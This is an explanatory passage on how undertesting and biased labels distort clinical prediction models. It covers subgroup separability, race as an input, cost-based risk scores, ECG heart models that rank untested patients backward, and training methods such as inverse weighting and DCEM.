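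When the researchers mislabeled images from Hologic machines, which produced 89% of all the images, the model's detection rate depended on the validation labels. With correct validation labels, the model detected 89.8% of dense Hologic images, close to the 91.5% it detected when nothing was mislabeled. When the validation labels had the same errors as the training labels, it detected 51.8%. The model had correctly scored many mislabeled images as dense, but the wrong labels caused these to be counted as false alarms. The researchers' procedure therefore raised the cutoff to bring the measured false-alarm rate back to 10%, which lowered the true rate for Hologic images to 1.2%.

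Correct validation labels helped much less when the mislabeled group was small. For Fujifilm images, which made up 2.7% of the total, detection fell from 92.3% to 75.0% with correct validation labels and to 72.8% with flawed ones. The same cutoff applied to all images, and the Hologic majority largely determined it. A hospital that uses a single cutoff could have the same problem with an undertested minority, even if doctors review every validation chart.

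### Whether the model can tell groups apart

How much of a testing gap a model learns depends on how well its inputs reveal each patient's group, a property that Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, call subgroup separability. For two groups, the chance of a positive recorded label ỹ, given the features, is a weighted average:

P(ỹ = 1 | x) = P(ỹ = 1 | x, a = 0) × P(a = 0 | x) + P(ỹ = 1 | x, a = 1) × P(a = 1 | x)

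The weights are the probabilities that a patient with those features belongs to each group. In the example above, a patient with a true risk of 10% would have a recorded risk of 6.0% in group 0 and 4.5% in group 1. If the features give no clue to the group, the model predicts 5.25%. If they make it 90% likely that the patient is in group 1, it predicts 0.1 × 6.0% + 0.9 × 4.5% = 4.65%. The prediction falls below the 5% action threshold once the probability of group 1 exceeds two-thirds, so this can happen even if the model cannot identify the group with certainty.

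Jones and Glocker illustrate this with experiments first reported by Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*. The researchers used skin photographs, retinal images and chest X-rays, and grouped patients by sex, age, race or skin tone, for a total of 11 combinations of dataset and grouping. They first trained models to guess a patient's group from the image. The AUC ranged from 0.642 for sex in retinal images to 0.986 for sex in chest X-rays. For White versus non-White patients, it was 0.936 and 0.951 in two chest X-ray datasets.

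They then mislabeled a random 25% of one group's positive images as negative, trained disease models on the altered labels and tested them against the original ones. When the AUC for predicting group membership was below 0.9, accuracy did not fall significantly for either group. The mislabeled images were a small part of the dataset, so the models could learn the right pattern from the other group's correct labels. As the groups became easier to tell apart, accuracy fell further in the mislabeled group, while the other group was mostly unaffected.

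The wrong labels also changed what the models learned. The researchers retrained only the last layer of each disease model to predict the patient's group, keeping the other layers frozen. Models trained on mislabeled data encoded more information about the group when the images contained more of it, while models trained on the original labels showed no significant pattern of this kind. Group membership had become useful for predicting the label only because the labels were wrong for one group.

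When groups are hard to tell apart, undertesting can still do harm that an audit comparing groups would miss, because enough wrong labels make the model less accurate for everyone by about the same amount. Missed cases in real hospitals are also unlikely to be random, so an AUC of 0.9 should not be treated as a general safety limit.

### Why deleting race may not help

*Role and Use of Race in AI/ML Models Related to Health* (2025) lists removing race from the training data as a common way to reduce bias. This works only if the remaining features do not reveal race.

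*Bias in vital signs* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) found that models can predict patients' race or ethnicity with some accuracy from just four vital signs: heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation. The models used measurements from the first 24 hours of intensive care, taken from 2014 and 2015 records. The study matched 844 Black patients with 844 White patients on age, sex, admission diagnosis and severity of illness, and the best model distinguished the two groups with an AUC of 0.74. For Hispanic and White patients, the same method gave an AUC of 0.67, with wide variation because each group had only 392 patients.

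The measurement most informative about race was oxygen saturation from a pulse oximeter, a fingertip sensor whose readings can vary with skin color. Using only that reading, heart rate and breathing rate, the researchers predicted race with an AUC of 0.72. The AUC fell to 0.60 when they replaced the oximeter readings with measurements from a tube in an artery. Blood pressure also carried some information about race, whichever way staff measured it. How often staff measured vital signs revealed little, with an AUC of 0.57.

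An AUC of 0.74 is well below the level at which Jones and colleagues saw significant damage, so a model using vital signs alone might reproduce only part of a testing gap. But a typical hospital model can also use past diagnoses, medications and earlier test results, which together probably reveal much more. Removing every informative feature isn't practical, since a sepsis model without vital signs would be of little use.

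Developers can train a model with and without the race field and compare its predictions for each group. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* (Licoppe, An and colleagues, 2026) did this for emergency patients. Even if the two models make similar predictions, race may still influence both, because they may be inferring it from the other features. Deleting race also does not correct any labels, so even a model that could no longer infer race would make predictions that are too low for both groups. Whether to include race deliberately is a separate choice that depends on what the model is for.

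### Wrong labels and too little data

Developers often try to improve a model's accuracy for a minority group by collecting more of that group's records. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, compared the harm from too few records with the harm from wrong labels. In some experiments they removed the disadvantaged group's records from the training data, and in others they relabeled some of its positives as negative. They then used unaltered test data to measure the difference between the groups in the share of positives the model detected.

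The table shows this difference for the two medical datasets. The disadvantaged group was women in the chest X-rays and people with dark skin in the skin photographs.

| | Unaltered training data | Whole group removed | 20% of the group's positives mislabeled | All of the group's positives mislabeled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Skin photographs | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

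In both datasets, mislabeling a fifth of the positives widened the gap more than leaving women or dark-skinned patients out of the training data entirely. The five non-medical datasets showed broadly the same pattern, with exceptions. Wrong labels widened the gap most where other features revealed a person's group. In two datasets where race was hard to infer (AUC below 0.7), even mislabeling every positive in the disadvantaged group did not change the gap significantly.

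Ceccon and colleagues suggest that when some labels are wrong, it may be better to leave the disadvantaged group out of the training data. Their medical results support this only weakly. With 20% of positives mislabeled, leaving out dark-skinned patients narrowed the gap by 0.05, but the results varied by more than that between runs. In the chest X-rays, leaving out women widened the gap by 0.03. There is a stronger case for checking labels before collecting more records, because if a hospital undertests Black patients, another 10,000 of their records from the same hospital will contain missed cases at the same rate.

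## Choosing what the model predicts and what it sees

Developers who suspect undertesting can have the model predict an outcome that depends less on who was tested, such as death, which hospitals learn of whether or not anyone ordered a test. They can also change the inputs, because some reflect clinicians' habits more than patients' health.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

US health systems run care-management programs, which give patients with complex needs extra support such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The programs are expensive, so health systems use commercial risk scores to choose whom to enroll. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used score at a large academic hospital. By industry estimates, such tools covered about 200 million people a year. The hospital automatically selected patients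 who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

The vendor had trained the score to predict health care costs. Sicker patients usually cost more, but cost also depends on how much care a patient receives. The 6,079 Black patients in the study had 58% more active chronic illnesses on average than the 43,539 White patients (1.90 vs. 1.20), yet their care cost only 12% more ($8,442 vs. $7,540 a year). The Black patients had fewer outpatient visits and more emergency visits.

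The score therefore understated how sick Black patients were. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients averaged 3.8. An auditor who compared scores only with costs would have found little wrong, because Black and White patients with the same score had similar costs. The researchers estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

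Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models to predict different targets. Among patients above the 97th percentile, 14.1% were Black when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic illnesses. The second figure is well below the 46.5% estimate because that estimate uses how ill patients actually were, which no model predicts perfectly. They also worked with the manufacturer on a score that combined predictions of health and cost. It reduced the excess illness among Black patients with a given score by 84%.

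Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, reanalyzed the case using synthetic data imitating 48,784 patient-years, which the original researchers had released. They converted the commercial score into a predicted number of chronic illnesses. The average prediction was almost exactly right, at 1.35 illnesses compared with 1.36 observed, but the converted score underestimated Black patients' illnesses by 0.65 more than White patients'.

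This gap had two sources. The score was too low by 0.78 illnesses for patients who had high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, and this group contained 49% of Black patient-years but only 33% of White ones. Within the group, the score also underestimated Black patients' illnesses by 0.61 more than White patients'. A hospital could reduce the first problem by correcting the score for everyone in the group, but that would leave the difference between Black and White patients within it.

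Modenesi and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their target: one predicted cost and the other predicted the number of illnesses. The racial gap was 0.13 illnesses in the illness model, 0.47 smaller than in the cost model. The cost model also overestimated women's illnesses by 0.73 more than men's, an error that did not appear in the illness model. The data were synthetic, so the results may not exactly match those for the original patients.

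A count of illnesses includes only diagnosed illnesses, and many diagnoses require a test. If clinicians undertest Black patients, the count understates their illness, and the true remaining gap is larger than 0.13. Modenesi and colleagues point out that an audit against a recorded outcome cannot detect bias in that outcome.

Most of these algorithms are proprietary, so outsiders cannot easily tell how many vendors have changed their prediction targets since 2019. A hospital buying a score can ask the vendor what target it used. It can also compare the score with blood pressure, blood sugar and other signs of uncontrolled illness, as Obermeyer and colleagues did.

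### Heart models that rank untested patients backward

Even a confirmed diagnosis can be a bad target. Schubert and colleagues, whose heart models did worse than chance among untested patients, traced the failure to a mismatch between the target and the input. Their models predicted acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart muscle, which doctors confirm by cardiac catheterization. The only input was an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity.

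The data came from the emergency department of an urban academic hospital. In 2,437 visits, the patient had a catheterization within ten days, and in 65,854 the patient had neither a catheterization nor a stress test. The researchers adapted three existing ECG models to predict which catheterized patients would have a blocked artery opened or bypassed. Among catheterized patients, the models' AUC ranged from 0.740 to 0.770.

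Untested patients had no such label, so the researchers checked who died or had a serious cardiac event within 30 days. The AUC for those events ranged from 0.381 to 0.478. An AUC of 0.381 means that a patient who later had an event scored lower than one who did not in about 62% of comparisons.

The models failed because some forms of the disease change the ECG and others often leave it looking normal. Doctors send a patient with a normal ECG for catheterization only if something else worries them, such as symptoms or a blood test. Patients who are catheterized despite a normal ECG are therefore unusually likely to have disease that the ECG doesn't show. A model trained only on ECGs and catheterization results learns to associate a normal ECG with higher risk.

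In a hypothetical example, 1,000 patients have a normal-looking ECG and 1,000 have an abnormal one. Hidden disease is equally common in both groups. Among patients with a normal ECG, doctors test 80% of those with hidden disease, because of their symptoms, and 5% of the rest. Among patients with an abnormal ECG, they test 90% of those with hidden disease and 80% of the rest.

| | Normal ECG | Abnormal ECG |
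|---|---|---|
| Patients with disease that ECGs usually show | 40 | 300 |
| Patients with hidden disease | 100 | 100 |
| Patients tested | 125 | 810 |
| Sick, among tested patients | 82 (66%) | 330 (41%) |
| Sick, among untested patients | 58 of 875 (7%) | 70 of 190 (37%) |

A model trained on the tested patients would learn that the risk is 66% with a normal ECG and 41% with an abnormal one. But among untested patients, those with an abnormal ECG are more than five times as likely to be sick as those with a normal one.

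Bayes' rule shows where the reversal comes from. Let h be the share of patients with hidden disease. Let q₁(x) be the chance of a test for a patient with ECG x who has hidden disease, and q₀(x) the chance for one who does not. Then:

odds of hidden disease if tested = h/(1 − h) × q₁(x)/q₀(x)

odds of hidden disease if untested = h/(1 − h) × (1 − q₁(x))/(1 − q₀(x))

In the example, the odds of hidden disease, h/(1 − h), are 1/9 for both kinds of ECG. Among tested patients, those odds are 16 times as high when the ECG is normal (80% divided by 5%) but only 1.125 times as high when it is abnormal. So 64% of tested patients with a normal ECG have hidden disease, compared with 11% of those with an abnormal one.

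The ranking reverses if this difference is larger than the difference in visible disease, which runs in the opposite direction. Here the first difference is 53 percentage points, and the difference in visible disease among tested patients is 28 points. Among untested patients, selection lowers the odds of hidden disease, so visible disease determines the ranking.

Labeling untested patients as negative would have worked better in this example. It would record disease in 8.2% of patients with a normal ECG and 33.0% of those with an abnormal one. Both figures are below the true rates of 14% and 40%, but they correctly show more disease among patients with an abnormal ECG. Leaving untested patients out of the training data is therefore not always safer than labeling them negative.

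Schubert and colleagues confirmed the mechanism in a simulation. They held hidden disease at 70% of cases and gradually shifted testing from random to fully targeted by ECG and symptoms. The AUC among untested patients fell below 0.5 about 60% of the way through this shift and ended at 0.38. With fully targeted testing, the AUC fell below 0.5 once hidden disease made up roughly 35% to 40% of cases. Neither selective testing nor hidden disease caused the reversal alone.

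Giving more weight to tested patients who resembled untested ones left the AUC at 0.378 when the weights were based on the ECG alone. The AUC rose to 0.638 when the weights were based on the true testing probabilities, which also depended on symptoms, but no real hospital knows those probabilities. Training only on visible disease also gave an AUC of 0.638, without any weights.

### Targets that match the inputs

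To see whether a better target would help real patients, Schubert and colleagues used ECGs from 18,909 patients in Chongqing, China, who had all had coronary angiography, an X-ray of the heart's arteries. They trained a separate model for each form of the disease and applied the models to the untested patients at the first hospital.

| Target | AUC for that target in Chongqing | AUC for later events among untested patients |
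|---|---|---|
| Sudden blockage of a coronary artery (occlusion) | 0.866 | 0.709 |
| Heart attack with a characteristic ECG pattern (STEMI) | 0.908 | 0.693 |
| Heart attack without that pattern (NSTEMI) | 0.737 | 0.680 |
| Unstable angina | 0.618 | 0.310 |
| Any acute coronary syndrome | 0.648 | 0.517 |

Unstable angina is reduced blood flow without measurable damage to the heart muscle, and it can occur with a normal ECG. Among untested patients, 2.7% of those in the lowest tenth of occlusion scores had a cardiac event or died, compared with 30.5% of those in the highest tenth. For the unstable angina model, the rate fell from 34.3% in the lowest tenth of scores to 5.7% in the highest.

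The combined target mixed these two patterns, and its scores barely predicted who would have an event. Unstable angina made up 70% of the acute coronary syndrome cases in the training data, so the broad diagnosis consisted mostly of the kind that an ECG shows least well. A model builder could easily have chosen this diagnosis as the target, since it is the one doctors want to make.

The unstable angina result may also have a simpler explanation. Patients with heart attacks probably counted as negatives for that target, which would have trained the model to give abnormal ECGs low scores regardless of which patients were tested. This explanation does not apply to the three models trained at the first hospital, which also ranked untested patients backward.

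The outcome used to judge the models is also imperfect. Many missed cases of acute coronary syndrome cause no event within 30 days, and some patients have an event for other reasons. An occlusion model might do well partly because abnormal ECGs are common in people with long-standing heart disease, who are more likely to die whether or not doctors missed anything.

The narrower target requires labels that distinguish the forms of the disease, and a model that predicts only occlusions offers little help to patients with unstable angina. To find those patients, developers would have to add symptoms and blood tests to the inputs.

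The study did not compare racial groups, but the formulas suggest how a difference could arise. The distortion depends on how strongly doctors respond to symptoms when the ECG is normal. If they respond more readily to White patients' chest pain, tests would reveal a larger share of White patients' hidden disease, and the relationship a model learned from White patients would fit Black patients badly.

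### Screening results and patients' own reports

A target depends less on clinicians' choices if the hospital measures it in everyone. Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles has routinely screened patients for depression after every live birth since 2017. *Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders* (Wong, Saini and colleagues, 2024) trained models to predict the results for 19,430 patients from information such as age, race, insurance, complications of pregnancy and earlier diagnoses.

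Most earlier models of postpartum depression predicted diagnosis codes or prescriptions, which a patient receives only after seeking care and being taken seriously. One such model predicted a higher risk for White women than for Black women, even after its developers tried to remove the bias. At Cedars-Sinai, however, patients from racial and ethnic minority groups had 1.47 times the odds of screening positive on one questionnaire and 1.38 times the odds on another.

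Among patients who screened positive, the share missed by the models trained by Wong and colleagues (the false-negative rate) was 18 percentage points lower for minority patients than for White patients.

The models also predicted a positive result 24 percentage points more often for minority patients than for White patients. The true gap in positive results is probably much smaller, because an odds ratio of 1.47 corresponds to a gap of at most about 10 points, whatever the rate among White patients. At least part of the lower miss rate therefore seems to come from more false alarms.

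Accuracy was modest, with an average AUC between 0.602 and 0.635. Earlier models, most of which predicted diagnoses or prescriptions or used previous screening results as inputs, reported AUCs from 0.60 to 0.93. This comparison makes the earlier models look better than they are if they were partly predicting who gets diagnosed. Measured accuracy will probably fall when a developer switches to a sounder target, even if the model becomes more useful.

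Questionnaires have biases too. Wong and colleagues cite studies in which low-income Black women reported milder symptoms than other women with equivalent diagnoses. The hospital also screened patients within nine days of delivery, so a negative result cannot rule out depression that begins later. The approach also depends on screening nearly everyone, because results from a hospital that screens selectively would have the same gaps as any other test given selectively. In Los Angeles County, fewer than one in four women receive screening or education about these disorders at their medical visits.

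Models can also be trained to predict patients' own reports of pain. Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021), in *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, used data from a long-running study of knee osteoarthritis in which staff X-rayed participants' knees and asked about pain on a fixed schedule. Black participants reported more pain than others whose X-rays looked equally bad to radiologists. The usual conclusion would be that the extra pain comes from outside the knee.

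The researchers trained a model to predict the patient's reported pain, rather than the radiologist's grade, from the X-ray. The racial gap in pain shrank by 9% when they compared knees of equal severity by radiologists' grades, and by 43% when they used the model's scores instead. The X-rays therefore contained signs related to Black patients' pain that the standard grading system missed, and a model trained to copy radiologists would have missed them too.

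This target also has drawbacks. Pain depends on mood, sleep and other illnesses as well as on the knee, and people use pain scales differently. Few hospitals record pain scores from every patient in a consistent way, so builders may have to collect them. A high predicted pain score doesn't show that surgery would help. Because some medical images reveal race, builders who copy the approach should check that their model predicts pain within each racial group and does not merely assign higher scores to Black patients.

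### Test orders as inputs

The decision to test can also enter a model through its inputs. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data due to processes within the healthcare system*, studied 272 common laboratory tests in the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of the tests, whether a patient had the test was significantly associated with survival three years later, regardless of the result. They compared the timing of the order with the result for 174 tests, and for 118 of these the timing predicted survival better.

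Test orders predict outcomes because they reflect a clinician's judgment. A doctor who orders a blood count at three in the morning is probably worried about the patient, and may have noticed something that no field in the record captures. This makes orders attractive inputs, especially since they are available before any results.

The danger is greatest when a doctor's suspicion produces both the input and the label. Suppose a sepsis label requires a blood culture, and the inputs include whether a doctor has ordered a lactate test, which can reveal that tissues are short of oxygen. Suppose also that doctors suspect sepsis in 60% of septic White patients and 45% of septic Black patients, and that they order both tests for the patients they suspect and neither for anyone else.

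If untested patients are labeled negative, no patient without a lactate order has a sepsis label. The model would learn to give all of them a risk close to zero, including the 40% of septic White patients and 55% of septic Black patients who were not tested. Its AUC on the recorded labels could be excellent, but it would only reproduce doctors' existing suspicions. Deleting the race field would not change this, because the groups differ in how often doctors order the test.

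Builders can leave out of the model's inputs any orders for tests that help create the label or that doctors usually order alongside those tests. They should also leave out anything recorded after the model makes its prediction. For example, a model meant to help doctors decide whether to order a culture cannot use the culture order as an input.

Removing the order fields may not be enough, because a laboratory result also shows that someone ordered the test. Filling in missing results with a typical value only partly hides this, since a model can learn to recognize the filled-in value. Removing all laboratory results would discard information about how ill patients are, so whether to keep each test's results depends on how unequally that test is ordered.

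### When another input makes predictions worse

*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows that when a model is trained on a label that is only a proxy for disease, adding an input can worsen its predictions of actual disease, even though it generally improves predictions of the recorded label. This is a risk for developers who give a model every available input, as they often do, on the theory that useless ones will have no effect.

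Their main example comes from policing, where courts want to predict crime but have data only on arrests. If two people have the same number of past arrests and one lives in a more heavily policed neighborhood, that person has probably committed fewer offenses, because each offense was more likely to lead to an arrest. If neighborhood has little effect on behavior, that person is also less likely to offend again but more likely to be arrested again. A model that uses neighborhood to predict arrests will therefore rank the two people's risk of offending in the wrong order.

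Clinics that test at different rates can produce the same problem. Suppose clinic A detects 80% of cases of a disease and clinic B detects 40%. Among patients with one recorded past illness, those at clinic B are sicker on average, because they had to be sicker for the clinic to find anything. Suppose also that their true risk of a new illness is 30%, compared with 20% at clinic A, and that the clinics have equal numbers of these patients.

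| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| True risk | 20% | 30% |
| Recorded risk, which a model predicts if it knows the clinic | 16% | 12% |
| Prediction if the model does not know the clinic | 14% | 14% |

The model that uses the clinic as an input assigns a lower risk to the sicker patients. Its root-mean-square error is 13.0 percentage points, compared with 12.1 for the model without that input, yet it would appear more accurate in any test against the recorded labels.

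The general condition follows from expanding the squared error. Write m(x, z) for the average recorded label among patients with features x and extra input z, which is what a well-trained model predicts. Among patients with the same x, adding z changes the mean squared error against true disease y by:

Var(m(x, z) | x) − 2 Cov(m(x, z), y | x)

The first term is never negative, so the extra input reduces the error only if the predictions rise with true disease strongly enough for the second term to outweigh the first. If the covariance is zero or negative, the input increases the error unless it leaves the predictions unchanged.

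When the prediction is linear in an input z, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues derive a simpler rule. Builders should leave z out if, among patients who are alike on the other inputs, it is associated with more recorded disease but less true disease, or the reverse. If the label differs from the truth only by random noise, the usual advice to include more inputs generally holds.

Model developers can measure how an input relates to the recorded label, but usually not how it relates to true disease. For that they need other evidence, such as a survey that tested everyone or an estimate of each clinic's testing threshold. Inputs that describe where and how a patient received care, such as the clinic, the insurer or the number of past visits, are the most suspect because they directly affect whether disease is detected.

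### Race as an input

Race can affect both a patient's recorded risk and the meaning of the other inputs, so researchers disagree about whether a model should use it. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (2023) summarizes the dispute. Critics object to judging individuals by their group's average and worry that using race as a predictor makes a social category look like a biological one. Developers fear that leaving race out will make predictions less accurate, especially for minority patients.

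The critics' strongest example is an equation that estimates kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. Until 2021, the standard version raised the estimate for Black patients by about 16% to 21% (Oza, 2026, *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants*). *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (2025) traces the adjustment to a conjecture that Black Americans have higher creatinine because they have more muscle. A higher estimate makes the kidneys look healthier, so the adjustment delayed diagnoses and transplants.

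Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality*, found a case where using race had the opposite effect. They studied colorectal cancer in 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, 69% of them Black. Risk calculators for this cancer take into account whether a parent or sibling has had it. Black participants were less likely than White participants to report this family history (5.9% vs. 8.4%) and more likely not to know it (7.2% vs. 4.4%), although their own rate of colorectal cancer was slightly higher.

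Family history also predicted cancer risk less well for Black participants. After adjustment for age, White participants with a known family history had 1.74 times the odds of developing cancer within ten years. For Black participants, the odds ratio was 0.98, so family history provided almost no information about their risk. A model without race applied a single odds ratio of 1.26 to everyone.

The researchers then added race to the model and let the effect of family history differ between the groups. The model without race had underestimated Black participants' risk and overestimated White participants', and adding race reduced both errors. The share of Black participants in the half of the cohort with the highest predicted risk rose from 66.1% to 74.4%, so more Black patients would receive screening if a clinic used the model to offer it. Ranking barely improved; the AUC among Black participants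 rose from 0.608 to 0.611.

Zink and colleagues attribute much of the difference to family histories missing from Black participants' answers. Missing answers alone probably cannot explain it. Suppose one person in ten has an affected relative, having one doubles a person's risk, and the survey records 80% of these histories for White participants and 50% for Black participants. People with a recorded history would still have about 1.96 times the risk of those without one among White participants, and 1.90 times among Black participants, because few people without a recorded history would have an affected relative.

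Mistaken reports about relatives' cancers could weaken the association more. Chance could too, since the confidence interval for Black participants runs from 0.72 to 1.29. The case for adjusting the model does not depend on the cause, but better family histories would help only if poor recording is the problem.

Undertesting changes the argument because it causes errors in the label. In the earlier example, 10% of each group were sick, but only 6.0% of group 0 and 4.5% of group 1 were recorded as sick. Adding race to a model that could not tell the groups apart would lower its prediction for group 1 from 5.25% to 4.5%, further from the true rate of 10%.

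If the true risk in group 1 is instead 20% and clinicians still find 45% of its cases, its recorded rate is 9.0%, and a model without race would predict 7.5% for everyone. Adding race raises the prediction for group 1 to 9.0%, which is closer to the truth but still less than half the true risk. Including race raises the undertested group's predictions only if the group's extra risk more than offsets its missed diagnoses.

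The colorectal cancer study came closer to the favorable case, because the researchers identified cancers from state registries and death records as well as from surveys. Some cancers may still have gone undiagnosed, but the results held under other definitions of the outcome. Zink and colleagues warn that adding race may not help a model trained on a biased label. Builders should therefore examine the label before they decide whether to include race, and remember that a model without a race field may still infer race from other inputs.

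### Race-based tools in late 2026

According to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), more and more specialties and institutions are giving up tools that use race. Kidney care has gone furthest. Clinicians began phasing out the old equation in 2022, and the national transplant network required transplant programs to submit corrections for Black patients on the waiting list. Oza reports that the change helped more Black patients gain access to transplants.

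*From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) reports that health systems still differ in how far they have adopted the 2021 race-free equation for estimating kidney function. In June 2026, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organizations called for a nationwide switch to race-free estimates in decisions about medication. Many of those decisions still rely on the much older Cockcroft-Gault equation.

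Other tools have changed more slowly. In 2025, the trade magazine For The Record cited a study that identified 48 clinical calculators with a race adjustment. Developers had revised only seven of them. In New York City, a coalition called CERCA worked with seven health systems from 2021 to 2023 and persuaded them to drop race from one of its three priority algorithms.

These efforts mostly concern published formulas, in which anyone can see the race term and calculate its effect. A machine learning model has no single number for race that can be removed, and its developers may not disclose its inputs. Hospitals that remove race from a model still need to keep it in patient records, because auditors cannot measure racial gaps in testing without it.

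## Training when many patients were never tested

Even with a well-chosen target, developers must decide how to handle patients who have no test result. They cannot tell from the records how many of these patients were sick, because the data would be the same whether none, some or all of them were. Every training method therefore relies on an assumption about untested patients. Developers can start with the simplest method and move to a harder one if the simplest method's assumption clearly fails at their hospital.

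### Labeling every untested patient negative

The untested-as-negative rule assumes that no untested patient is sick. If clinicians decide whom to test using only the recorded features, a model trained on these labels learns:

P(ỹ = 1 | x) = P(y = 1 | x) × P(t = 1 | x)

If untested patients are labeled as negative, the model predicts a patient's risk multiplied by the chance of being tested. Suppose two patients both have a 30% risk, but clinicians test 80% of patients like the first and 20% of patients like the second. The model predicts 24% for the first and 6% for the second.

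The rule uses every record and needs no additional model, so it is a convenient baseline, especially where clinicians test nearly everyone at risk.

### Training only on tested patients

Developers can instead drop the untested patients and fit the model to real test results. This assumes that tested and untested patients with the same features are equally likely to be sick:

P(y = 1 | x, t = 0) = P(y = 1 | x, t = 1)

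If so, a double standard in testing does not bias the labels. Suppose 1,000 White and 1,000 Black patients have identical features and a 10% risk, and clinicians test 400 of the White patients and 200 of the Black patients. The tests find about 40 and 20 cases, which is 10% of those tested in each group. The undertested group contributes less data, but the data are correct.

The method works less well when clinicians test almost no patients of a certain kind, because the model then has to extrapolate from other kinds of patients. Chang and Wiens expect this to be common, since doctors often order a test only if a patient has particular symptoms.

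The assumption fails when clinicians act on facts that are missing from the record. *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2023) gives an example from British breast cancer data. Routine mammograms in the United Kingdom start at 50, and younger women who have one are at much higher risk than those who do not. A model trained only on tested women predicted that cancer risk rises with age and then falls sharply, which contradicts medical knowledge. More flexible models produced a similarly implausible trend. The same problem affected the heart models that ranked untested patients backward.

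### Weighting by testing probability

Weighting also uses only tested patients, but gives more influence to those whom clinicians were unlikely to test. The developer trains one model to estimate each patient's testing probability, then trains the disease model with these weights:

weight = 1 / P(t = 1 | x, a)

A tested patient who had a 25% chance of being tested counts as four patients, to represent that patient and three similar ones who were not tested. The model that estimates the chance of testing should include the patient's racial or ethnic group, even if the model that predicts disease does not, because clinicians' decisions about whom to test may depend on it.

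Suppose 900 patients with mild symptoms have a 5% risk of disease and 100 with severe symptoms have a 40% risk. Doctors test 90 of the patients with mild symptoms and 80 of those with severe symptoms. The average risk is about 21% among tested patients but only 8.5% among all patients. Giving each tested patient a weight of 10 if their symptoms are mild and 1.25 if they are severe restores the original mix and an average risk of 8.5%.

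A model that distinguished mild from severe symptoms would predict 5% and 40% with or without the weights. Weighting helps mainly when a model is too simple to fit every kind of patient, because it improves the fit for the patients most common in the hospital rather than those doctors test most.

Very low testing probabilities make the results unstable. A tested patient who had a 2% chance of being tested counts as 50 people, so a single unusual result can change the model. Developers often cap the weights, which reduces this problem but leaves part of the imbalance uncorrected. Balachandar and colleagues treated any probability below 5% as 5%, so nobody counted as more than 20 people.

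Weighting does not help with unrecorded facts, because it still treats each tested patient as typical of untested patients with the same features. In the breast cancer data, it produced the same false age trend. It also failed in the heart-disease simulation by Schubert and colleagues unless the weights used the true testing probabilities. With those weights, the predicted probabilities were more accurate than with training only on disease visible in the ECG (mean squared error 0.183 versus 0.214).

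*Learning Risk Scores Robust to Unobserved Confounders* (2026) extends weighting to decisions that depended on unrecorded facts, such as something a caseworker learned in conversation. The user must estimate how strongly such facts could have influenced past decisions. This estimate and the data define a range of plausible weights, and the method searches for a risk score that performs well even under the least favorable weights in that range. If the estimate is too high, the score may lose accuracy by guarding against a problem that does not exist.

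### Disparate Censorship Expectation-Maximization

Another approach is to infer the missing labels, most simply by training a model on tested patients and using it to label each untested patient as sick or healthy. Balachandar and colleagues tried this on the breast cancer data, where only 3% of tested women had cancer. The model labeled every untested woman healthy, which gives the same labels as the untested-as-negative rule.

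Using probabilities as labels avoids this problem. An untested patient with an estimated risk of 0.30 counts as 30% sick and 70% healthy. Chang and Wiens's method, Disparate Censorship Expectation-Maximization (DCEM), repeatedly revises these probabilities. It adapts expectation-maximization, a standard technique that alternates between estimating missing values and refitting a model to them.

DCEM assumes that patients with the same features have the same risk, whatever their group and whether or not they had a test. It has five steps:

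1. Train a disease model on tested patients only.
2. Train a second model to estimate every patient's testing probability, t̂, from their features and group. This model stays fixed from here on.
3. **Expectation update.** Give each patient a working label, Q. For tested patients, Q is the test result. For untested patients, it is the disease model's current estimate.
4. **Maximization update.** Retrain the disease model on all patients, choosing the estimates ŷ that minimize the total of the loss below.
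5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the model stops improving on separate validation data.

The loss for each patient is:

L(Q, ŷ) + Q × L(ỹ, ŷ × t̂)

Here L is cross-entropy, L(q, p) = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), which grows as the prediction p moves away from the label q. The first term keeps the new estimate close to the working label. The second term compares the recorded label with ŷ × t̂, the estimated chance that the patient is both sick and tested.

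An untested patient has a recorded label of 0, so the second term becomes −Q log(1 − ŷt̂). This term falls as ŷ falls, so it pulls the estimate down, and the pull is stronger when the testing probability is high. For one untested patient, the estimate that minimizes the loss is:

ŷ = [1 + 2Qt̂ − √((1 + 2Qt̂)² − 4Qt̂(1 + Q))] / [2t̂(1 + Q)]

Suppose an untested patient's current risk estimate is 0.30. If her testing probability was 0.8, the update lowers the estimate to (1.48 − 0.971) / 2.08, or about 0.245. If her testing probability was 0.2, the new estimate is (1.12 − 0.971) / 0.52, or about 0.287. As the testing probability approaches zero, the new estimate approaches 0.30.

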